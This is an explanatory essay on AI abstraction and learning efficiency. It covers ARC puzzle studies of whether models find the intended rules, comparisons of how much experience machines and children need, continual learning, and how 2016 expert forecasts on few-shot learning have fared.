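- Blue fills all 9 cells of its rectangle, a density of 100%.
- Red has lost 9 of its 25 cells to the blue square, so its density is 16/25, or 64%.
- The rule picks red, which is indeed at the bottom.

If a blue plus sign made of five cells replaces the blue square, the smallest rectangle around it still has nine cells, so its density is 5/9, or 56%. Red has lost only five cells, so its density is 20/25, or 80%. The rule selects blue, which is on top.

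Claude's rule fitted every example in the real puzzle and would have solved all its test grids, so accuracy alone could not have shown that the rule was unintended. Puzzles about stacked shapes produced the most rules of this kind. When the models were given digits, 71% of the rules that fitted the examples in those puzzles were unintended, compared with about 30% for the average concept.

Some unintended rules relied on luck. One puzzle had only two plausible answers, a line along the top or down the right side, and o3's rule had no sound way to choose between them. Other rules listed a separate case for each example or used the arbitrary numbers that stand for colours.

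To test how much models depend on those numbers, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&". GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model too closely to the digits. That is plausible, but the result does not show that the model was using numerical shortcuts. As with the shuffled alphabets, the unfamiliar symbols may also have made the puzzles harder to read, and the model may split rows of punctuation into tokens less conveniently than rows of digits.

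### Whether the stated rule is the real one

A model could state one rule and follow another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule would produce its output grid. When the grids were given as digits, the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. When the answer is correct, a match is only weak evidence that the model followed its stated rule, because the density rule and the intended rule give the same grid.

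Wrong answers are more informative about whether a model used the rule it stated. When o3 was given the grids as digits and could use Python, it got 117 grids wrong, and in 61 of these its rule fitted the examples but was not the intended one. Since its rules and grids matched 98.1% of the time overall, nearly all of those 61 wrong grids must have followed from its stated rules. That would be a strange coincidence if the rules had nothing to do with the grids. But the models had to write the rule before the grid, so a model could have found its answer one way, described it another way and then produced a grid to fit the description.

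A stated rule also describes only one attempt. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of cases. The overall share of each category stayed about the same, so the table fairly describes how often a model uses each kind of rule, but it can't show which rule the model will use on a particular puzzle.

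People's rules have had less scrutiny. The participants wrote them after learning that their answer was right, so they could have come up with a rule to explain a lucky guess, and the study does not report how well their rules matched their grids. The closest comparison is an earlier experiment by Sam Acquaviva and colleagues, which Moskvichev and colleagues describe. People wrote instructions for solving ARC puzzles, and other people tried to follow them without seeing the examples. The instructions worked about 88% of the time. This is lower than the models' figures, but the test was harder because a stranger had to be able to use the instructions.

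### How people search and go wrong

To study people's reasoning without relying on what they said about it, Ahn and colleagues logged every change participants made to the answer grid and when they made it. The 40 supervised participants looked at a puzzle for an average of 22 seconds before changing anything, and longer at harder ones. Among the 220 online workers, those who tried the same easy puzzle tended to make similar changes, while approaches to hard puzzles varied. But people drew no less directly on hard puzzles, which suggests that they had mostly worked out a rule before they began to draw.

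Over as many as 75 ARC puzzles, the online workers started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate, perhaps because they were tired. Practice therefore did not seem to help them find the next puzzle's rule, whereas most of a small neural network's ARC score comes from training on such puzzles.

Many people also made the same mistakes. In one puzzle, any group of fewer than three touching cells of the same colour has to turn green, and the wrong answers were concentrated on two grids. In another, participants had to complete a rotating pattern by adding a red segment. On the first attempt, 54 of them got it right, but more gave one of three wrong grids. Some participants went straight to one of these wrong grids, while others started over and still ended up with one.

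So people also settle on rules that the designer did not intend. The ConceptARC comparison would miss most of these, because it collected human rules only for correct answers. For o3, it also counted the rules behind wrong answers, which made up 61 of the 137 unintended rules. Ahn and colleagues did not ask for rules, so it is unclear from their data how many of the shared mistakes came from a rule that fitted every example and how many from overlooking something.

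### Sight or abstraction

The models did far worse when the puzzles came as pictures. Without Python, each of the three solved between 4% and 6% at the medium setting. With Python, o3 solved 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid. The other two barely improved.

Beger and colleagues found that the quality of the rules fell less than the accuracy of the answers. The next table counts all responses, right or wrong, from models with access to Python. The figures for intended rules with digits are calculated from the shares they published.

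| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grid, digits | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| Intended rule, digits | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| Correct grid, pictures | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Intended rule, pictures | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |

Accuracy overstated how well o3 and Gemini abstracted when puzzles were given as digits, though this was not true of Claude. It understated the abstraction of all three models when puzzles were given as pictures. Gemini, for example, stated the intended rule for four times as many picture puzzles as it solved. Ranking the models by accuracy was also misleading, since o3 solved 20 percentage points more of the digit puzzles than Claude but stated the intended rule equally often.

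Much of the models' failure on pictures therefore came from poor visual perception. They got the size of the grid wrong, placed objects slightly out of position or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's responses to pictures, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The scores for different concepts fit this explanation. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 53% and people 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, where the solver has to reproduce most of a large grid, o3 scored 23% and people 89%.

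The models also found the intended rule less often from pictures, with Claude's share falling from 57% to 14%. A model that misreads the examples will infer the wrong rule, so misreading could explain the whole drop, but these results can't rule out that the models are also worse at inferring rules from pictures. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones can evidently get more from a picture of a grid, since images helped Tufa Labs' program at ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

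### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has understood "keep the topmost shape" can do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test five other uses. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", an earlier term for a model that passes a test on a concept but fails closely related questions that a person who passed could answer. After seeing a puzzle's examples, the model has to:

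- write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it, with all five judgements correct;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that contains a mistake;
- work backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it.

If the rule is "keep the topmost shape", working backwards could mean taking a grid with only an orange L and adding another shape below it. The researchers used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and a set of 50 new puzzles called P-ARC. The columns headed "all five" show how often a model got all five uses of the same rule right.

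| Model | ARC-AGI-1, usual test | ARC-AGI-1, all five | P-ARC, usual test | P-ARC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Some of this fall is arithmetic. A model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, and to separate it from difficulty with particular uses, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had managed all five uses. When it had to do each of the five once, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When it had to do a single use five times, it failed at least once in 20.2%. They conclude that variety exposes more failures than repetition does. But the difference is small,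 and it almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) without the task of making up a pair. For this model, most of the failures seem to reflect general unreliability rather than an inability to apply a rule in a new way.

They also report that models frequently contradict rules they have written correctly. When a model had written a correct program and then gave a wrong answer in another use, the program disagreed with that answer 79% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. A high figure is close to inevitable, because an answer that follows a correct program should be right. The rate of wrong answers is more useful. By the paper's counts, after a correct program about 9% of the other answers were wrong on ARC-AGI-1 and 24% on P-ARC. Each use took place in a new conversation, so the model could not look at the program it had written, but 24% is still a substantial failure rate for a solver that had already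 worked out the rule once.

The models had particular trouble rejecting plausible mistakes. On P-ARC, they accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong answers that people had drawn or designed. A few of those answers might fit another reasonable rule.

The study has no human scores for the five uses. The researchers kept a P-ARC puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the usual way, so it is unclear how far above 8% an ordinary person would score on all five. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning. Claude's score on all five fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it had no reasoning allowance, which suggests that a larger allowance might raise the scores. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which did far better at ARC-AGI-3 than the American models in the table.

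### Ten test grids for each puzzle

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated puzzles with a program that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might draw red markers around and inside a yellow rectangle, select the ones inside, and colour them green. Selecting the objects above something instead would make it a puzzle about "above and below". They made 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator could name the intended concept for nearly 97% of the puzzles.

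The best language model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It did well on "center" (83%) but poorly on "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%), though the counting puzzles used an awkward format, with the count drawn as stripes over the original grid. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Together, the models solved all ten in 69%, so most of the puzzles were solvable.

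Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't apply rules consistently. Ten test grids give better evidence than one, but requiring all ten to be right is a harsh standard. A solver that knew every rule but had a 10% chance of slipping on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Without human scores on the same puzzles, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from careless mistakes that people also make.

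They also looked inside the models. A language model represents the text of a puzzle as long lists of numbers, and similar lists suggest that the model treats two puzzles as alike. The researchers compared these lists at the end of the third example, measuring how often two puzzles with the same label were closer to each other than to a puzzle with a different label. Chance would give 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73.4% for puzzles that shared an action, such as recolouring, removing or moving something. At the same point, it was 64.5% for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept. Comparing only puzzles that looked alike lowered the figure for actions by less than two percentage points.

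The model therefore seems to represent something more general than how the grids look, but it groups puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by ideas such as "inside". Mondorf and colleagues concede that they have not shown that the model uses these groupings when it answers. People might also sort the puzzles by action if asked to.

Anyone can download the language models in this study, which lets others repeat the work but excludes the strongest systems of late 2026. Even the downloadable Qwen models in that year's ARC Prize contest were newer than those in the study. Newer models may well state rules better, since Astra's notes during the ARC-AGI-3 games were precise enough to plan from.

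### When an unintended rule is good enough

Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with the concept people would use, not as errors. If such a rule worked in every case, it would be hard to find anything wrong with it except that it is harder to explain.

The paper's figures suggest that relying on unintended rules was a weakness and not just a difference of style. With digits and Python, o3 stated an intended rule 275 times and drew the right grid in 264 of those cases, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule 137 times and drew the right grid in 76, or 55%. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. All the unintended rules fitted the examples, but nearly half failed on the next grid.

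Others come close to the intended concept but express it in an unfamiliar way. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini gave a rule that deletes a magenta cell if it touches black space connected to the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is a good definition of "outside", and arguably more exact than what most people would write. The rule fails only because it checks one cell at a time. A solid magenta block of nine cells outside the shape would lose its outer eight cells but keep the middle one, which touches only magenta. If a small repair made the rule work in general, it would be odd to deny that the model had the concept.

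Even the designers of these tests can disagree about how far a rule should extend. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. One published puzzle generator extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Beger and colleagues argue that nobody could reasonably infer that extension from the examples. When they tested the models' programs on the generator's broader versions of the puzzles, only about 3% passed, but they did not count the failures against the models.

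Testing a rule on more grids helps only if the new grids vary the feature the rule wrongly relies on. Claude's density rule gave the right answer on every test grid in its puzzle, and it would do so on thousands more if the top shape were always solid. To catch the error, a tester has to think of using a top shape that isn't solid, such as the plus sign.

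## 2013 to 2026: how much experience machines and people need

Suppose a model works out "keep the topmost shape" from two examples, states the rule correctly and applies it to every new grid. It has met two of the standards in the first section, because it is accurate and has the intended concept. But it had read trillions of words before it saw those examples, so it may still have needed far more experience than a person. Sceptics have raised this objection to few-shot results since GPT-3. Assessing it means estimating how much experience people and machines take in and deciding which parts should count.

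### Words heard and words read

The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a child surrounded by talk hears up to a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of five. A child who hears little gets about a tenth of that. By his estimate, a 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for years may have reached 400 million words.

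Many developers keep the size of their training data secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes it. DeepSeek says it trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the figure as 33 trillion. At 0.7 of a word per token, the average in GPT-3's tests, 33 trillion tokens is about 23 trillion words.

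| Person | Words heard or read | V4-Pro's words for each one of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 3.8 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 380,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 770,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 58,000 |

At a million words a month, a child would need 1.9 million years to hear as much as V4-Pro was trained on. The conversion from tokens to words is rough because the training data covers many languages, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The gap has also grown since GPT-3, whose training data Frank puts at 500 billion tokens, only about 6,000 times what the talked-to five-year-old has heard. In a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025), he described the difference as at least a thousandfold to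 ten-thousandfold, and sometimes a millionfold.

A machine may not need 380,000 times as much language to do what a five-year-old does. V4-Pro knows a great deal that no child knows, and Frank points out that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models complicated ones. A fairer experiment gives a machine about as much experience as a person and compares what each learns. Researchers have tried this with games, text and video.

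### Two hours of Atari

In 2013, DeepMind described a deep Q-network, or DQN, that learned Atari games from the picture on the screen. The network estimates how many points will follow each possible move and mostly makes the move with the highest estimate. Training corrects the estimates that turn out wrong. The best-known version, from 2015, played each game for the equivalent of 38 days. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Lake, Ullman and colleagues pointed out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that the network had almost 500 times as much play as the tester.

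Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues later proposed a test that takes this advantage away. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) gives the rules of Atari 100k: 26 games, with 100,000 moves in each, which is two hours of play. *JEDI* (2026) sets out the usual scoring:

score = (machine's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points)

A score of 1, or 100%, counts as human level. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference earns 30.5. The program Simulus earned 148.9, so its score is (148.9 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 511%.

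EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, was the first program to pass the human reference on both averages, with a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. It learns a model of the game and uses it to look several moves ahead, as a chess program does. Programs that learn such a model but don't search ahead have done less well. The best of them in early 2025, TWISTER, had a mean of 162% but a median of 77%, according to *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025). Most of these programs use a separate network for each game, but *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 110.4% for a single model that plays all 26 games.

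The mean is a poor guide to how many games a program plays well. A few games in which a machine's quick reactions earn enormous scores can raise the mean even when the machine has barely learned to play many others. For the first ten games in alphabetical order, *Simulus* (2025) reports scores of 778% on Boxing, 511% on Breakout, 330% on Crazy Climber and 308% on Assault, and between 6% and 45% on the other six. The mean over the ten is 207% and the median is 44%.

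The human standard is also narrow. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the human scores from DeepMind's original work, with one fixed score per game.

Even so, these results are strong evidence against the view that neural networks inherently need hundreds of times more experience than people. The networks in most of these programs start with random weights, so they have no prior experience of balls or walls, while the human tester had decades of it. These programs have far less total experience than the tester and still beat the tester at some of the games.

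Some of that efficiency comes from the test conditions. The games are deterministic, so the same moves always have the same result, and a program can partly memorise what works. Programs like the one in *Simple, Good, Fast* also practise on games that their own model generates, so two hours of real play can supply much more than two hours of training. Researchers have also spent years adjusting their designs to the same 26 games. By Chollet's standard, under which a test must be new to the developer as well as the system, the researchers did some of the learning.

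### A hundred million words

Since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that they chose the limit because children can learn a language from fewer words. The organisers' text includes film subtitles, children's stories and speech addressed to children. Entrants may go through their data about ten times.

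Language models don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. One test pairs a correct sentence with a faulty one, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks", and checks which the model considers more probable. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They also measured how closely models' preferences match people's for the past tense of made-up verbs. For "veed", people might say "veeded", "ved" or "vode". The match began to improve only after the first 10 to 50 million words of training.

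The entries did worse on tests of understanding. They scored below both the Llama model and people on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored within a few percentage points of 50%, the score expected from guessing, on a test of everyday knowledge.

The models also largely lacked the ability that made GPT-3 famous, learning a task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test them this way, but found that so little training data did not produce reliable in-context learning, so they had to fine-tune the models instead. They cite the finding that induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes through 100 million words come to about 1.4 billion. A child who has heard far less can pick up the rules of a new board game at school,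 as Frank notes.

The number of words can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lake and Baroni's network learned invented words from a few examples without reading any web text. Chan and colleagues found that the pattern of repetition in the data also matters. About as many words as a child encounters might therefore be enough if the text were right, or if the network used it better.

Nobody has found the right combination yet. In the 100-million-word category, no entry in 2025 beat the previous year's winning design on the overall average. It is also unclear whether the way adults talk to children is what models' training data lacks. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites an experiment in English, French and German in which training on such speech did not consistently improve models' grammar.

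In 2025, BabyLM entrants could also train with pictures or get feedback from a larger model. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own models and no entry with feedback beat the best text-only entries. They merged both options into the main categories for 2026 and still listed in-context learning as an open problem.

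The 2026 contest added a category for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese together. One entry's description on FriendliAI gives the model's average score as about 45 to 47, compared with 38.86 for the organisers' best model. The entry chose the grammatical English sentence 84.7% of the time, but scored only 57.8% on judging whether one English sentence follows from another, where guessing among the three answers would score 33%. These are the entrant's own figures, but they fit the pattern of earlier years.

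### One child's camera

Text leaves out nearly everything a child sees, so researchers have used SAYCam, video from cameras that three small children wore on their heads. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), each child wore a camera for about two hours a week, and one child's recordings from ages 6 to 30 months total 194 hours.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network called CVCL on 61 hours of this child's video, as *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes. Like a prototypical network, CVCL represents its inputs as points in a space, but its training moves each picture closer to the words somebody said at that moment. If an adult often says "ball" while the child is looking at one, the word ends up near pictures of balls. The network learned to match a number of words to the right objects and could extend some of them to objects that were not in the recordings.

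If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, 61 hours is less than 1% of the child's waking time over those two years. CVCL therefore shows that a network with no built-in knowledge of word meanings can learn some of them from a small sample of one child's experience. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the work with video from all three children, using automatic transcription to obtain about seven times as much data.

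But naming visible objects is an early step in learning a language. CVCL doesn't learn to hold a conversation or follow a story, and models of this kind easily go wrong in new surroundings. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on SAYCam did very poorly on video from adults' head cameras. The three children in SAYCam lived in four homes, while the adults filmed at 74 sites, from a greater height and with many unfamiliar objects in the background. A toddler can still recognise a cup when seeing it from an adult's height.

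The models also trained in a way no child does. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) explains that earlier work shuffled the recordings and went through them repeatedly, while a child gets each day once and in order. Jeffrey Bowers argues that such differences undermine any conclusion about children. This is a fair objection to treating CVCL as evidence of *how* children learn. It goes too far for the narrower question of whether the information is in the recordings, since a model can learn it from them even when they are shuffled.

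### Evolution, childhood or neither

A person comes to a new puzzle with an inherited brain and the experience of childhood. Whether a language model learned the puzzle from "as little experience" as the person depends on whether its pretraining corresponds to the inherited brain or to the childhood.

The case for counting evolution is that a language model starts from random weights and can't tell a word from noise, while an infant is born with senses, drives and connected brain regions that took hundreds of millions of years to develop. Frank's first explanation for children's efficiency is that evolution may have given them core knowledge of objects and agents, or a brain structure that acquires it quickly. If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for the child, then it is unfair to count the model's trillions of words but not the child's evolutionary history, and the comparison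 should begin when both meet the new task.

But the genome is too small for evolution to have passed down anything like the detailed knowledge that pretraining puts into a model. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up over 2,000 times as much space. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A list of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, at 37 bits each, would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

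The genome could still have passed on something more useful. Zador concluded that it must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that much of animals' behaviour is innate. A good procedure for learning, or the expectation that hidden objects still exist, might take very few bits, and 750 megabytes leaves plenty of room for such things. So the size of the genome limits how many facts a person can inherit, but it is weak evidence of how much of a head start she has on an ARC puzzle.

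The argument for comparing pretraining to childhood is that pretraining teaches a model things people learn from parents, schools and books, such as English, arithmetic and the rules of baseball. On this view, the ratios in the table are the right ones, and the model learns very inefficiently. Defenders of the model can reply that counting words underestimates the child's experience. At 12 waking hours a day, a five-year-old has had about 22,000 hours of sight, sound and touch, and could act on what she saw. Frank lists this experience, and conversation with adults, as his other explanations. BabyLM's disappointing results with pictures and feedback are weak evidence against these explanations, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects.

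Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks pretraining has no human counterpart. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that it is meant to fill the role of both evolution and childhood. But he said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, yet understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because a five-year-old can already recognise cars well enough to drive, as Sutskever remembers he could at that age.

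He doesn't think that explanation works for mathematics and programming. Our ancestors did neither, so evolution can't have prepared us for them specifically, yet people still learn them quickly and reliably. He infers that people have "better machine learning, period". This is a good argument against a special inherited talent for each subject, but a weaker one against general priors, since mathematics draws on the same basic notions of number and space that ARC assumes. People have also worked for a long time to make textbooks and programming languages easier to learn, which may be part of the reason people learn these subjects so quickly.

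Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026) that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a person's long-term learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning. He agreed that the difference in efficiency is real and unexplained, but guessed that it doesn't matter.

We can reasonably treat pretraining as given, as we do with an adult's schooling, when asking how a finished model will cope with an unfamiliar task. But we have to count all of it to judge whether machines can learn a language, or a new field with few books, as efficiently as people do.

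### Keeping what was learned

People also keep what they learn. An office worker who finds out on Monday that a client hates phone calls still knows it on Friday. A standard language model loses the same fact when the conversation ends, because its weights haven't changed. Continual learning means learning from one task or day to the next without losing what was learned before.

Training a network's weights on each day's experience can spoil what it learned earlier, because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show it. The network multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results.

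1. In the first lesson, the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2. Starting from zero, training raises both weights to 1, and 1 + 1 = 2.
2. In the second lesson, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. The second input is zero, so only *a* affects the answer, and training raises it to 3.
3. The network now answers the first lesson with 3 + 1 = 4, which is wrong.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answers for both lessons, and training that alternated between the lessons would have found them. This is why developers shuffle their data and why the child-video models saw their recordings out of order. But to add one week's work to a large model this way, a developer would have to mix in enough old material to preserve everything else the model has learned. Test-time training on ARC avoids the problem by discarding the changes after each puzzle, which also discards whatever the model learned from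 it.

Most products work around this with longer prompts and saved notes. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens, or about 700,000 words, which is roughly what the child in Frank's upper estimate hears in three weeks. Amodei compares reading that much to days or weeks of human learning. He says a programming model with a company's whole codebase in its prompt can understand at once what would take a new employee months.

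Patel replied that programming is a special case, because most of what a newcomer needs is already written down in the code. He had tried to get models to pick the best clips from his interviews. They did a "seven-out-of-ten job", and he had no way to help them improve over time as he would with a human editor. An editor learns what Patel's audience likes through months of small corrections, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down. Notes contain only what their writer thought worth recording, which can be a handicap even within a single game. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes.

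Six months of talk at the child's rate would be more than 8 million tokens. Patel pointed out that users report models get worse with very long prompts. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said that the memory needed to serve long prompts is expensive, and that a model trained on short texts will struggle with longer ones.

Some researchers have had limited success with changing the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), co-written by Ekin Akyürek, describes a model that reads a passage, writes out its implications and trains on them, then answers questions without the passage. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after it had learned to write more useful implications. But as it trained on more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. *SIEVE* attempts something similar with the Kalamang material, and *Continual Visual and Verbal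 Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* addresses learning from a child's video as it arrives. These experiments cover a series of short passages, one book or one kind of video, which is far less than half a year of experience in a job. In February 2026, Amodei described continual learning as something Anthropic was still working on.

### Better learning, or enough learning

Sutskever's main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Such failures seemed inconsistent with the same models' excellent test scores. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second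 to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, but more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

The analogy fits the winning ARC contest entries well, since they trained on millions of practice puzzles. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because it rests on an imagined pair of students and on the failures of models from 2025. Sutskever declined to say what better learning would consist of, though he took people as proof that it is possible.

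Amodei replies that models generalise when their training is broad enough. An early OpenAI model trained on a narrow range of text, and improving on that text barely helped it with other kinds. Its successor trained on a wide sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. If he gave such a model the sizes and prices of some houses, it could roughly estimate the price of the next. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. He expects this to generalise too, once the tasks are varied enough.

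Patel asked why developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use particular office programs if the models can already learn new things on the spot. Amodei answered that the aim is to provide variety, not to cover every skill. His answer is coherent, but one would expect the same answer if models did need practice on each kind of task, so it is little evidence either way.

GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence for Amodei's side, because it learned those games without any change to its weights. A learner that generalised dramatically worse than people in every respect could hardly have done that, even with practice on similar games. But each game takes a person about twenty minutes, while a job takes months to learn. Sutskever imagines a future system that, like a very bright 15-year-old, knows little but can learn any job by doing it. Nobody has yet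 shown that models with fixed weights can do that when most of what the job requires isn't written down.

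## The dates advocates and sceptics have given, and how they fared

Some predictions about learning from little data are now old enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when computers would manage various tasks. The six tasks below limit how many examples or how much practice the machine gets, or require it to work out rules for itself.

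| Task | People asked | Median wait | Even odds by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge | 33 | 6.6 years | start of 2023 |
| Recognise a new object in real scenes as well as a typical person, after one labelled image | 32 | 9.4 years | autumn 2025 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice, after less than 10 minutes of play | 44 | 12.4 years | autumn 2028 |
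| Spend time in a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it | 52 | 14.8 years | spring 2031 |
| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one document in both languages | 35 | 16.6 years | start of 2033 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 42 | 17.6 years | start of 2034 |

Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The last column shows roughly when the average curve reaches 50%.

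### The six tasks ten years later

The Atari date passed almost four years ago, but it is hard to say whether the forecast was right. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the human reference on at least half of the Atari 100k games, but it needed two hours of play, six times the forecast's limit. The reference was a professional tester, presumably better than a novice, so EfficientZero also had to meet a higher standard than the forecast set. A large language model might need much less practice, but it would break the rule about game-specific knowledge, since the web is full of advice on Atari games.

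The forecast is also hard to refute because the researchers were estimating when each task would become feasible. A later survey in the same series, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) from the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, defines a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible even if nobody has tried it.

The question about recognising a new object uses a platypus as its example. Web training data includes plenty of platypuses, so a model trained on it could find one in a nature photo without one-shot learning. A proper test would need an object missing from the training data, photos of it in many settings, and human scores on the same photos. Omniglot has human scores but covers only handwriting. BPL had already beaten those scores in 2015, and the researchers still expected a wait of nine years, presumably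 because real scenes are much harder. The nine years ended in autumn 2025, but results on handwriting can't show whether the researchers were right.

The evidence on the random game is better. In September 2026, about two years before the date in the table, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median first-time player on 96.0% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Systems may train on other games for this question, unlike the Atari one, so Astra's pretraining does not disqualify it. But the ARC games are small and turn-based, while a randomly chosen computer game might need quick reflexes or dozens of hours of play. Astra's result therefore covers only part of what the researchers were asked about.

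The Kalamang experiments also meet an easier version of the translation task. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same book. The forecast requires matching a team of experts, with only one document in both languages and no grammar book or word list. Still, the result came about nine years before the date in the table, and most people would have thought it impressive in 2016.

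ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require models to find differential equations, but Claude Opus 5 and Astra both wrote the rules of unfamiliar games in symbols. That is at least a step towards the virtual-world task, which isn't due until 2031. The Go task is due last. By the question's estimate, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had played 100 million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. To meet the condition, a program would have to manage with 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo.

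### How firm the dates are

Each date combines the answers of a few dozen people, who could disagree widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives three panel members' estimates of the chance of one-shot learning within five years, which were 10%, 50% and 95%. Averaging them would give a combined forecast of 52%, or about even odds, even though one of the three thought it very unlikely and another was almost certain.

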